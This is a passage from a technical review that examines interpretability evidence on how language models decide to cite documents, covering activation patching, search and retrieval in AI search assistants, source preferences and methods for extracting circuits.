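where A and B are the outputs of two heads, equal to 1 in the relevant run and 0 in the distractor run. Restoring A alone gives a score of 0.2. Corrupting A alone leaves 0.35, a loss of 65 per cent, because the last term needs both heads. Corrupting B alone loses 80 per cent. The two losses add up to 145 per cent, so a head whose corruption removes 60 per cent of the behaviour does not account for 60 per cent of the mechanism. There may be several such heads.

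The figures are only rough evidence of this structure because they compare a standout head with the usual range for single heads. But Van Dort and Heuss report the same asymmetry more generally, finding that small corruptions at many sites sharply reduce citation.

Components that are jointly necessary may not perform separate checks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the same pattern can arise when a later component depends on an earlier one. In its invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting the head's output breaks the completion, but restoring it alone does nothing if the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Both parts are necessary to a single lookup, so the middle layers of Llama could contain several tests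 of the document's relevance or several steps of one test. Van Dort and Heuss hypothesize that these layers perform conjunctive checks, and say that confirming this would require path patching.

A patch that damages the computation generally can also appear to have a specific effect, because it tends to shrink strong preferences of any kind. A smaller lead looks like a lost citation in the relevant run, where the bracket leads, and like a recovered citation in the distractor run, where the full stop leads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately for this reason. Van Dort and Heuss also acknowledge that they cannot always tell whether a component promotes the bracket or suppresses the full stop.

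### Assembly in the later layers

In the proposed third stage, later components gather these signals at the last token of the answer and make the bracket a more likely next token than the full stop. Van Dort and Heuss give the MLP in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 24 as examples. Layer 16 is also within the band from layer 10 to layer 20, so the stages overlap.

A late component can score highly without contributing to the decision. Its output in the relevant run already reflects the computation in all the layers below it, so restoring that output also restores their results. Head 13 in layer 24 might combine the evidence, or it might pass on a decision from layer 15. The experiments did not trace connections between components, so the order of the stages is inferred from the order of the layers and positions and from a plausible reading of what each component does.

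### Turning the components up and down

Van Dort and Heuss selected components whose average patching score exceeded a threshold of 0.10 or 0.20. To test these components on failures, they multiplied each component's output by a factor α. Setting α to 1.2 lengthens the vector that the component writes into the residual stream by 20 per cent, and setting it to 0.6 shortens the vector by 40 per cent. Once the components are known, scaling them adds almost no computation to a run.

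| Test | α | Result | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, missed citations | 1.2 | Over 90% recovered | Not stated |
| PopQA, spurious citations | 0.6 | 69% suppressed | 9 of 13 |
| HotpotQA, exactly the required documents cited | 1.2 | 0.001 to 0.024 | About 7 to about 163 of 6,808 |
| HotpotQA, the same with a correct answer | 1.3 | 0.0006 to 0.018 | 4 to 124 of 6,808 |

The "over 90 per cent" figure for recovered citations is given without a denominator, so it could mean 10 missed citations out of 11 or 1,000 out of 1,100. Recovering them had a negligible effect on answer accuracy. The figure for spurious citations is 9 of 13, a sample so small that the 95 per cent interval runs from about 42 to 87 per cent. Answer accuracy fell slightly in the spurious-citation case.

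These interventions are causal evidence that the components affect whether the model cites. Cases where the model failed to cite are a fairer test than the prompts used to find the components, because van Dort and Heuss excluded such cases from that search. However, they report no control that scaled randomly chosen components by the same factor. A small change may be enough to recover a missed citation, so without that control it is hard to say how much of the recovery is specific to these components.

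Across all of PopQA, turning the components up produced more citations of relevant documents but also slightly more citations of irrelevant ones, and turning them down reduced both. The best compromise was a small increase, with α at 1.1.

A general shift in the tendency to cite would produce this pattern. Suppose the bracket preference is 3 and −0.5 on two prompts with relevant documents and −1.5 on one with an irrelevant document. Raising all three by 1 fixes the missed citation and changes no other decision. Raising them by 2 also makes the model cite the irrelevant document. The shift improves accuracy up to a point without making the model better at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

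Van Dort and Heuss tested whether the components matter beyond the single-document prompts by reusing them, without adjustment, on HotpotQA. Under the strict measure, a response passes only if it cites all the required documents and no others. The pass rate rose more than twentyfold, but the gain was 2.3 percentage points, and 97.6 per cent of responses still failed. Some failed because the model wrote "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number.

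Choosing the right documents is also a different decision from opening a bracket. The search compared only the bracket with the full stop, so it could not find components that select a document number. A model that cites more often will sometimes name the right set of documents, and responses that cited some of the required documents also became more common. Dassen and colleagues computed their scores at the document number, in the same 8-billion-parameter model, but those scores are correlated with correct citations and do not show what causes them.

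### Does citation run in parallel with answering?

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can produce a citation through a separate process that runs in parallel with the one that generates the answer. If so, a model could answer from memory and cite a document merely because a name matched. They reasoned that a faithful citation would depend on the model's representation of the answer, so patching that representation should have a large effect, but the effect was not among the strongest they found.

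We would expect a weak effect even if the citation depended heavily on the answer. If the model writes "Kampala" in both runs, its representations of that word are much the same in both, and swapping them changes little. Patching would miss this dependence for the same reason it would miss a check on whether the document is about capitals. Van Dort and Heuss also list a correct answer token as necessary for the citation, which is hard to reconcile with a process that ignores the answer.

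It is also unclear which position had the weak effect. The model computes the logits for the token after "Kampala" from the residual stream at the last token of "Kampala", so replacing the whole stream there at the top layer must close the entire gap, whatever the mechanism. According to the paper, the late layers also assemble the decision at this position. A weak effect would make sense for lower layers, for single components, or for the earlier position from which the model predicts the answer. In the lower layers at "Kampala", however, it might only mean that information about the document has not yet reached that position from the question.

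The scaling experiments are better evidence that a model's decision to cite can be separate from how it finds the answer. On PopQA, amplifying the components added over 90 per cent of the missing citations while barely affecting the answers. The added citations appeared because amplification made the citation bracket more likely, regardless of what the model had used to find the answer. Repairing citations this way could therefore create post-rationalised ones, because success is measured without checking whether the model used the document.

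Even this result could occur without separate components for answering and citing. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 6 logits, while the bracket that opens a citation trails the full stop by 0.5. Raising the lower-scoring option by 1 logit in each case would make the model choose the bracket but would not change its answer. A change to components shared by both processes could therefore alter the citation and leave the answer the same.

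On HotpotQA, however, scaling raised answer accuracy from only 0.55 to 0.64. That is about 600 more correct answers among 6,808 questions, several times the number of additional responses with a strictly correct citation. The components may help the model use the documents as well as cite them. Alternatively, because a response counts as correct if it contains the answer string, scaling may have changed the form of the responses so that they contained the string more often.

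Citation and answering could also share their first stage and then separate. The match at "Uganda" might lead the model to read the capital from the document and, by another route, to open a bracket. Patching the answer would then have little effect on the citation, but the two would still tend to occur together because they share a cause. Many such citations would be faithful, but not those where the match triggered the bracket and the answer came from memory.

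Van Dort and Heuss show that particular components affect the preference for a bracket, and that information about the document reaches the bracket through the question. They also say their work demonstrates mechanistically that a citation need not follow from finding the fact in the source. This goes further than their evidence because, as they acknowledge, they did not map the circuit that generates the answer or test whether it overlaps with the citation components. It is still an inference that these components form a process separate from answering.

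### What maps of answering add

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) mapped part of the answering process in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for in-context attention heads, which contribute when the model answers from a document, and parametric heads, which contribute when it answers from memory. They used a modified backward pass that distributes the answer's logit over the activations that contributed to it. For each head, they averaged this contribution over questions with a document that contradicts the model's memory, then subtracted the average over questions with no document. They classified the 100 heads with the highest differences as in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest as parametric heads.

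Disabling 20 heads of the relevant kind reduced the share of correct answers by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the dataset and setting, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. Disabling parametric heads did little harm when the model had a document. Answering from a document and from memory therefore depend on partly different heads in this model.

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* found a similar division in Llama-3-8B and two other models. Patching about ten attention heads reduced the probability of an answer taken from the document to below 5 per cent. A comparable effect on answers from memory required patching more than 30 heads, and the most important components of the two circuits overlapped little.

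One finding from that work gives the parallel account some indirect support. The researchers replaced the answer in a document with something implausible, such as a punctuation mark, so that the model answered from memory. The head they use for attribution still attended strongly to the place where the answer should have been. So one part of a model can locate the relevant passage while another supplies the answer. Nobody has shown that the preference for a bracket depends on a head of this kind, but if it does, the model could cite a document that it had located but not used.

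Both studies used the same model, so a first comparison could check how many of the citation components are also in the lists of heads from Kahardipraja and colleagues. The model has 1,024 attention heads, so about one in ten citation heads would be among the 100 in-context heads by chance. A much larger overlap would be evidence against separate processes for answering and citing, though the same head could still write different information for the answer and for the citation bracket.

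## What would a complete map of a citation decision contain?

In van Dort and Heuss's experiments, the document was already in the prompt, the reply had already begun, and there was usually only one document to cite. A deployed search assistant such as ChatGPT has to do more than this. A complete map would follow the citation through six stages:

1. The model decides whether to search the web.
2. It writes queries, and a search engine returns pages.
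3. It reads the pages.
4. It forms an answer from the pages, from memory or from both.
5. It decides whether to attach a citation.
6. It chooses which document to name.

The chance that an answer cites a particular page is then a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(returned | search) × P(cited | returned)

Suppose the model searches for 80 per cent of questions and, when a search returns either of two pages, cites that page 40 per cent of the time. If half of the searches return the first page, the model cites it for 16 per cent of questions. If 5 per cent return the second, the model cites it for 1.6 per cent of questions, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from retrieval.

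Attribution methods for language models cannot explain why a search engine returned one page and not another. Ablation deletes text from the prompt, while patching and gradients need activations, and a page that was never returned adds no text to the prompt and produces no activations. These methods could at most explain why the model wrote the query it did.

### Searching and retrieving

Models differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

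Some of this variation may come from the instructions that companies give their models, so the researchers swapped instructions between OpenAI models. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched for 478 prompts instead of 634. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 169 instead of 140. Sharing the same instructions narrows the gap between the two models, but at least two-thirds of it remains.

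These experiments changed the input and counted searches, but the components that trigger a search are still unmapped. In an open model, one could look for them as for the citation bracket, by patching activations and measuring the logit of the token that starts a search minus that of the most likely first word of a direct answer.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, made the retrieval stage easier to observe by sending 651 questions about home internet services to the models behind two search assistants and recording the searches. GPT-5.4 nano, the model behind their ChatGPT data, on average consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 of its citations were to pages its own searches had returned. In conversations donated by ChatGPT users, Amani and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of the cited addresses were missing from the recorded results. They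 attribute these citations to the model's memory, though an incomplete record of the searches would produce the same gap.

Memory also affects which pages the model retrieves. GPT-5.4 nano wrote about four queries per question, and 28 per cent of its queries contained a brand the user had not named. It included a brand in its queries in 67 per cent of cases when it would have recommended that brand without searching, and in 11 per cent of cases otherwise. Context attribution could correctly find that an answer depended on a retrieved page but miss that the model's memory had led to that page.

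Between two runs of the same question on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7 per cent and the cited pages by 15 per cent. A map of one citation therefore has to include the actual queries and results from that run, because repeating the question produces different ones.

Chen and Koudas also compared pages of the same website to see why some received more citations from ChatGPT over 90 days. Properties of the page, such as its length, headings and similarity to the questions, explained 2.8 per cent of the variation. How often the search returned the page and how often it ranked in the top five explained 32 per cent (95 per cent interval 24 to 42).

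A page's content helps determine whether the search returns it, so content and retrieval are not competing causes. A page must also be retrieved before it can be cited, so some relationship was to be expected. More than half of the variation remains unexplained, partly because search results change and the researchers recorded them after collecting the citations. Their records explained 42 per cent of the variation in the last days of the collection but only 14 per cent in the first two weeks.

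Studies that record only the visible citations cannot separate retrieval from selection. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries and found that 37 per cent of the domains appeared only in the AI engines' citations. Either the AI engines retrieved different pages, or they retrieved similar pages and cited different ones. Chen and Koudas's records favour the first explanation for ChatGPT, because 97 per cent of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the queries it issued.

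### Reading the pages and forming an answer

More is known about what happens inside the model when it reads a document. Kahardipraja and colleagues separated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's in-context heads, used for answering from a document, from its parametric heads, used for answering from memory. They then looked for two specialised groups, both made up mostly of in-context heads. Task heads draw mainly on the words of the question, and retrieval heads on the words of the answer in the document. Activity related to the question peaks in the middle layers, and activity related to copying the answer in later ones.

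To test these roles, the researchers recorded the outputs of task heads while the model read a question about where Peter Higgs was educated. They added those outputs to a run on a biography of Mila Kunis with no question, and the model named the University of California. They ran a similar experiment on parametric heads, and tested retrieval heads by forcing their attention onto a poem title hidden in a text. The table gives recall, the percentage of the expected words the model produced.

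| Heads | What the experimenters did | Recall | Recall with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Added outputs from a question to a text with no question | 94.8 | 18.0 |
| Parametric | Added outputs about one person to a question about another | 38.8 | 6.7 |
| Retrieval | Forced attention onto a hidden title | 93.5 | 15.9 |

The heads can evidently do what their names imply, though the evidence for parametric heads is weaker. Forcing a head to attend to a title shows that the head can copy, but it doesn't show when the head copies in an ordinary answer.

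Kahardipraja and colleagues also trained a probe on the retrieval heads to tell whether the first word of an answer came from the document or from the model's memory. The probe had an AUC of 0.95 on this model, and the heads' attention pointed to the right word in the document 97 per cent of the time. The training documents contradicted the model's memory, so these results may not hold when the document and memory agree.

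Reading and remembering are not fully separate either. Disabling in-context heads lowered accuracy even when there was no document, probably because these heads also process the question. Disabling parametric heads slightly increased the share of answers that followed a false document, which suggests that memory and the document compete. How the two combine when they agree is unmapped. The study examined only attention heads, so the role of the MLPs is also unmapped.

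### Citing and choosing a document

Van Dort and Heuss's list of components that affect the opening bracket is a partial map of the decision to cite. Many of these components are in layers 10 to 20, and Kahardipraja and colleagues found that the model processes the question mainly in its middle layers. The heads that process the question might also process the instruction to cite. Van Dort and Heuss could not have detected a head that processes only this instruction, because both of their prompts contained it. Comparing prompts with and without the instruction could reveal such a head.

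The best evidence on which documents a model chooses to cite comes from outside the model. Amani and colleagues measured how many of the pages returned by a search were cited in the answers. The table gives their figures for users' conversations. The first column includes only answers with recorded queries, so ratios between it and the other columns are approximate.

| Platform | Pages returned per prompt | Pages cited per answer | Share of results cited |
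|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.2 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

ChatGPT and DeepSeek cite similar numbers of pages, but DeepSeek cites a higher percentage of its search results, mainly because its searches return fewer. This citation rate is therefore a poor measure of how selective a model is. It also depends on the product built around the model. When the researchers used the companies' APIs, the rates ranged from 10.6 per cent for GPT-5.3-chat to 39.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Grok-4.3 at 25.5 per cent.

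Amani and colleagues found that between 14 and 53 per cent of claims, depending on the platform and setting, were supported by a search result that the answer did not cite and by none of the pages that it did cite. They describe these claims as relying on uncited results. However, they measured only whether a result supported a claim, not whether it influenced the answer, so some of the claims may have come from the model's memory.

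Experiments that change the search results are better evidence of causes. Chen and Koudas gave models eight real sources per question and rotated their order. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60 per cent of answers when it came first and 43 per cent when it came last. The Gemini model cited it in 57 to 59 per cent of answers regardless of position. A map of how a model chooses sources may therefore need a component that tracks position for some models but not others.

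The name of a website can also affect the choice. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models acting as agents that search for products, accommodation or scholarly works and select some of the results. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in all three types of search.

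They then compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the median model selected the worse item 68 per cent of the time. It did so 2 per cent of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19 per cent when both were neutral.

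Items from a preferred website might also be better in ways that the requirements didn't cover, so Song and colleagues changed the labels. Hiding web addresses and website names weakened the preferences, and restoring them widened the gap between preferred and avoided websites by about 12 percentage points on average. When they swapped the labels of two items without changing their text, every model selected items more often under the preferred label in every domain, by 2.5 to 64.7 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in van Dort and Heuss's study, the increase was 43.7 points for products, 11.8 for scholarly works and 4.1 for accommodation, though the accommodation result could be due to chance.

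Such preferences can come from training. Song and colleagues invented pairs of retailers and trained models on 5,000 choices in which the better product carried one retailer's name 80 per cent of the time. The models then chose that retailer in 70 to 75 per cent of tests with equally good products. When the better product carried each name equally often in training, the models showed almost no preference. This does not prove that existing preferences arose the same way. A map of the finished network might show where it represents a website's name and how this affects the choice, but not which training examples created the preference.

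Chen and Koudas found that publishers' names had a much smaller effect. They gave models descriptions of five products, each with an outside excerpt about it. Revealing the excerpts' publishers changed the product rankings only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as rerunning the same prompt did. The effect may be smaller because these publishers only wrote about the products, while the websites in Song and colleagues' shopping tests sold them. Neither experiment measured whether a publisher's name changes which page an answer cites.

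To cite the right document number, a model has to keep track of which text belongs to which document. How the model chooses the number internally is unmapped, and nobody seems to have patched activations at the position where it writes "3" instead of "2".

### Why a list of components is not a circuit

Patching finds components that matter, and ARC-JSD can rank them with less compute, but neither shows how the components work together. Two heads with high scores for the citation bracket might be connected or might act independently, and van Dort and Heuss did not do the path patching that would distinguish these cases.

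*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) criticises fixed lists of retrieval heads for overlooking how retrieval changes from one generated token to the next. Different heads may matter for "Kampala", the bracket and the document number.

Components may also compensate when others are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. If a head directly adds 2.0 to the bracket logit but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.5, other components have made up 1.5. A patching score would then show a quarter of the head's direct contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across model sizes and families, but it was incomplete and varied between prompts.

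In ordinary redundancy, both heads contribute in the intact model, whereas a backup head may contribute almost nothing until the main head is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of which of the two is then responsible for the output. To explain a citation the model has already written, one needs to know which head acted at the time, but to predict the effect of disabling that head, one also needs to know its backup. A complete map would have to include both and label them differently.

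The result can also depend on how researchers extract and compare circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained small transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary version with those in a version where most weights were zero. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight heads would give.

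Many heads had equal scores, however, and the program had broken these ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028, though the networks, extracted circuits and scores were unchanged.

Exact ties are less likely with patching scores, but thresholds create a similar problem. Van Dort and Heuss used cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.20, so a component that scores 0.11 is on only one of the two lists. Repeating an extraction is not enough to rule out such effects. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the overlap between groups of connections was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, the threshold, the treatment of ties and a random baseline. They also cite work arguing that several structurally different circuits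 can each preserve a model's behaviour on one task.

### A circuit for a narrower task

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, give a fuller account of how models handle a short puzzle. Box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, the model must name what is in R, which is now the sock. To do this it must track which object belongs to which box, much as it must track which passage belongs to which document number.

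Oh and Demberg first patched the residual stream at individual positions to find where information about the boxes and objects affects the answer. They then used path patching to search backwards from the output, keeping up to 50 heads at each of five steps, and removed heads that contributed little. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 attention heads remained, in four groups:

1. One group carries information about the swap forward.
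2. The next uses it to find the position of the right box.
3. The third works out which object to look up.
4. The last attends to that object and raises its logit.

The researchers tested the third group by replacing its attention pattern with one from a prompt that required a different object. The logit of the object at the new location rose by 6.79. When they changed only the names of the objects in the second prompt, the logit of the new name rose by just 0.26. The group therefore seems to control which location the model attends to, rather than carry the object's name.

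To evaluate the circuit, they replaced the outputs of all attention heads outside it with averages and tested 300 new prompts. The margin in the table is the average difference between the correct object's logit and those of the alternatives, first in the full model and then in the circuit.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Accuracy, random heads | Margin, full model and circuit |
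|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 8.87 and 2.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 17.83 and 14.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.84 and 2.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 4.72 and 3.70 |

The Gemma-2-9B circuit has an accuracy of 0.89 but has lost more than two-thirds of the full model's margin. Accuracy does not reflect most of this loss because the correct object usually still ranks first. For the smallest Llama model, the circuit has the same accuracy as the full model but a larger margin, so it does not reproduce the full model either. It could even fail on different prompts and still have the same accuracy.

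This account includes connections, tested roles and new prompts as well as a list of components, but it is still incomplete. The count of 38 covers only attention heads, and Oh and Demberg warn that the circuit may omit backup components. The main task also has only one swap, and every object is a single token.

### Tests for a citation map

A map of the citation decision should pass similar tests:

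1. Sufficiency: keep the circuit, replace everything else with average activations, and compare the bracket preference with the full model's on each prompt.
2. Necessity: disable the whole circuit and check that citations disappear, while disabling equally many random components in the same layers does little.
3. Prediction: use the map to forecast the model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt before running them. If the model only matches names, it should cite a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, and fail to cite one that answers the question without naming the country.
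4. Several documents: move the relevant passage from Document 1 to Document 4, and check that changing the activations the map identifies also changes the number.
5. Other models: look for the same steps in another model family, even if different heads carry them out.

Checking whether the map includes backup components requires an additional test. Let F measure how well the model cites, M be the full model, C the circuit and K any group of components in the circuit. Then F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). If removing one head stops the circuit from citing but barely affects the full model's citations, the circuit is missing a backup. A circuit of 38 heads has about 275 billion such groups, so experimenters can test only a sample.

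Testing whether citing is separate from answering requires comparing the two circuits directly. An experimenter would extract both from the same prompts, using invented facts so that the model has to read the answer in the document, then disable each circuit in turn and measure the effect on the other task. When measuring the bracket preference, the experimenter should supply the answer's wording so that a wrong answer does not change the text before the bracket.

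| Relationship | Bracket preference without the answer circuit | Answer's probability without the citation circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Citation depends on answering | Falls | Unchanged |
| Shared components | Falls | Falls |

If the circuits share a head, patching its connections to the answer and to the bracket separately would show whether it sends the same information to both.

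### Is one complete map a reasonable goal?

A single map of all six stages would be hard to keep accurate, even for one product. The search engine is outside the model and its results change, so a map of the retrieval stage would soon be out of date even if the language model stayed the same. Chen and Koudas compared ChatGPT's citations in separate two-week periods. Adjacent periods shared 40 per cent of the variation between pages of a website, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14 per cent.

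Errors also accumulate across stages, so high accuracy at each stage does not guarantee a reliable account of the whole. If a separate map for each of the six stages were right 89 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would be right for only about half of the citations. Some errors might cancel out.

Mapping one stage in one model, for a defined set of prompts, is a more reasonable goal. Computation is not the main obstacle, since Oh and Demberg's slowest experiment, path patching in the 12-billion-parameter model, took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. For the earlier stages, a log of the queries and returned pages would be more useful than any map of the model's components.

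A map of the particular heads involved in citation would apply only to the model studied, but other models might follow the same steps using different heads. Oh and Demberg found broadly similar groups of heads in Gemma and Llama, although the groups represented the information differently. Changing the signal a head uses to search for an object redirected its attention in Gemma-2-9B but had little effect in the Llama models, where changing the signals at the boxes and objects worked better.

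## What would a cheaper method need?

Exact leave-one-out attribution takes one run for every source, so its cost grows with the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that estimates can avoid this growth. If the model meets a condition called stability, their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε, with a number of calls proportional to

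√log(1/ε) / ε

The number of calls does not depend on the length of the prompt. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many calls, whether the prompt has 100,000 tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method using the same kind of call can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

### Dimming words instead of deleting them

Derivatives describe gradual changes, so the algorithm gives each token a variable w that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted). Every attention head multiplies the token's attention weight by 1 − w, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Setting one token's w to 1 has the same effect as deleting that token and leaving the others at their original positions.

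The response's log-probability is now a function of all the dials, and a Taylor series describes it near the full prompt. The linear terms give each token's effect for small changes. The second-order terms form a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, and the third-order terms form a table with an entry for every group of three.

Stability means that these tables shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues measure a table's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and require that for every positive number B,

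size of the table of degree r ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where α(B) does not depend on the length of the prompt. If α(4) is 1, the sizes are at most 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, and everything after the pair terms changes a leave-one-out score by at most 1/48. Because the limit applies to all the entries together, only a few tokens can have strong interactions, however long the prompt is.

One forward and one backward pass give the linear terms exactly. The pair terms for 3,000 tokens form a table of nine million entries, but a token's leave-one-out score needs only the entry that pairs the token with itself. The algorithm avoids computing the full table by perturbing all the tokens at once by random amounts and calculating how the gradient changes.

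Suppose the first token's row contains 0.3 for itself and 0.2 for a second token, and the random amounts g₁ and g₂ are each 1 or −1. The change in the gradient gives 0.3g₁ + 0.2g₂ for the first token. Multiplying this by g₁ gives 0.5 if the signs agree and 0.1 if they differ, so the average over many random directions is 0.3, the entry we want. Each random direction gives one such sample for every token. The algorithm uses random complex numbers instead of signs because they also work for the higher-degree terms.

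Backward differentiation computes a gradient, and forward differentiation follows a change in one direction. An earlier method for training data used only forward differentiation, which mixes all the table's entries into a single number. Applying forward differentiation to the gradient keeps each token's row separate, so there is less noise to average out. The algorithm also uses the same samples to find the most uncertain scores, then measures those exactly by deleting the corresponding tokens.

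### How much the guarantee is worth

With ε at 1/16 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the settings in the proof require about 19,500 calls. Deleting each token of a 3,000-token prompt in turn takes only about 3,000. The guarantee is also weak at this accuracy. Under the same assumption, the linear terms alone are within α(4)/12 of the true scores, and the thousands of extra calls only tighten that bound to α(4)/16.

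Even α(4)/16 can be a large error, because α(4) is at least four times the size of the gradient. If one source has a linear effect of 3 on the log-probability, then α(4) is at least 12, so the permitted error is at least 0.75, or a factor of about two in probability.

The lower bound, by contrast, is too low to be informative at ε = 1/16, where the constants in its proof put the minimum far below one call. The proof uses functions with only pair terms, for which each call gives little information about the entries that matter. The two results establish how the number of calls grows as the required error shrinks, but not the minimum number at the accuracy a citation study needs. The lower bound also doesn't apply to methods that can examine the network's computation directly.

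Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one prompt, which contained 12 short news items and a question about what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item mentions the coating. They measured that item's effect exactly, kept it in the prompt and estimated the effects of the other 11 from eight random directions, repeating the experiment 128 times. The estimated sizes of the tables fell over the first four degrees, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from forward differentiation alone.

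This is weak evidence that stability holds in general. The other items are about subjects such as a giant turnip and a lantern festival, so the test does not show how well the algorithm measures sources when several of them matter. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and acknowledge that deleting each of the 12 items in turn may be faster.

The saving also depends on access to the model's gradients and higher derivatives, and on being able to run the model on complex numbers, whereas leave-one-out needs only response scoring. Each call takes more computation, since a gradient alone takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass. The algorithm also misses repeated facts, as exact leave-one-out does.

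### Training once and reusing the result

An operator with many answers to attribute could do most of the computation in advance. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do this for components by training one score for each of them:

1. Choose at random how many components, k, to keep.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output blended with its output from a different prompt, in proportion to its weight.
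4. Measure how far the model still prefers the right answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Every weight rises with k, so the larger circuits contain the smaller ones. One training run therefore ranks the components for circuits of every size.

Arora and colleagues used 5,000 steps in their extended tests. If each step uses one pair of prompts, as in the published algorithm, training takes the equivalent of about 20,000 forward passes. Patching each of the 1,056 components of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompt pairs takes 105,600 forward passes.

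On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains in circuits of different sizes. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerate the preference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a measure of only whether the circuits still prefer the right answer. On that measure, their method came first or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component.

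The method also beat exact patching of single components on the benchmark's score, although the two produced similar rankings. One likely reason is that training replaces many components at once. If either of two heads is enough for the task, patching each alone gives both a score of zero, but training penalises replacing both.

Scores trained on subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B also worked well for addition and for a task about months. But the scores describe a whole dataset, so scores trained on citations would identify the components that usually matter for citations, not the ones that produced a particular citation.

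### Learning how to search

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a network to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. At each step, the network removes one or more connections or stops. It gets a higher reward for a smaller circuit and a large penalty if the circuit no longer reproduces the full model's output closely enough. Khadka trained it on 12 behaviours, then used it on seven others without further training.

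Training the network took about 600,000 passes, and each use takes about 2,500. ACDC, the automated search that patches connections one at a time, took between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour, averaging about 8,300. The trained network would therefore have to be used on about 100 behaviours before it saved any computation.

Its circuits were also worse, missing the faithfulness target of 0.9 on four of the seven new behaviours. Faithfulness is 1 for a perfect match with the full model and 0 for an empty circuit. Further training on each behaviour improved the circuits but took about 40,000 passes, more than ACDC used on any behaviour. Even then, ACDC found smaller circuits that met the target on nine of the ten behaviours compared. On the tenth, naming a country's capital, ACDC never reached the target. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can transfer to new behaviours, not that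 it reduces total computation.

### Finding connections without interventions

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that uses no interventions or gradients. It records activations over many prompts and uses LASSO, the regression method also used in ContextCite, to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. It treats each non-zero weight as a connection.

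They tested it on 17 tasks with small transformers whose circuits are known. The error is the number of connections that differ between the true circuit and the one found.

| Method | Average error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

The speed advantage was larger for sparse features. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for predicting people's professions, compared with 908 seconds for a method based on interventions.

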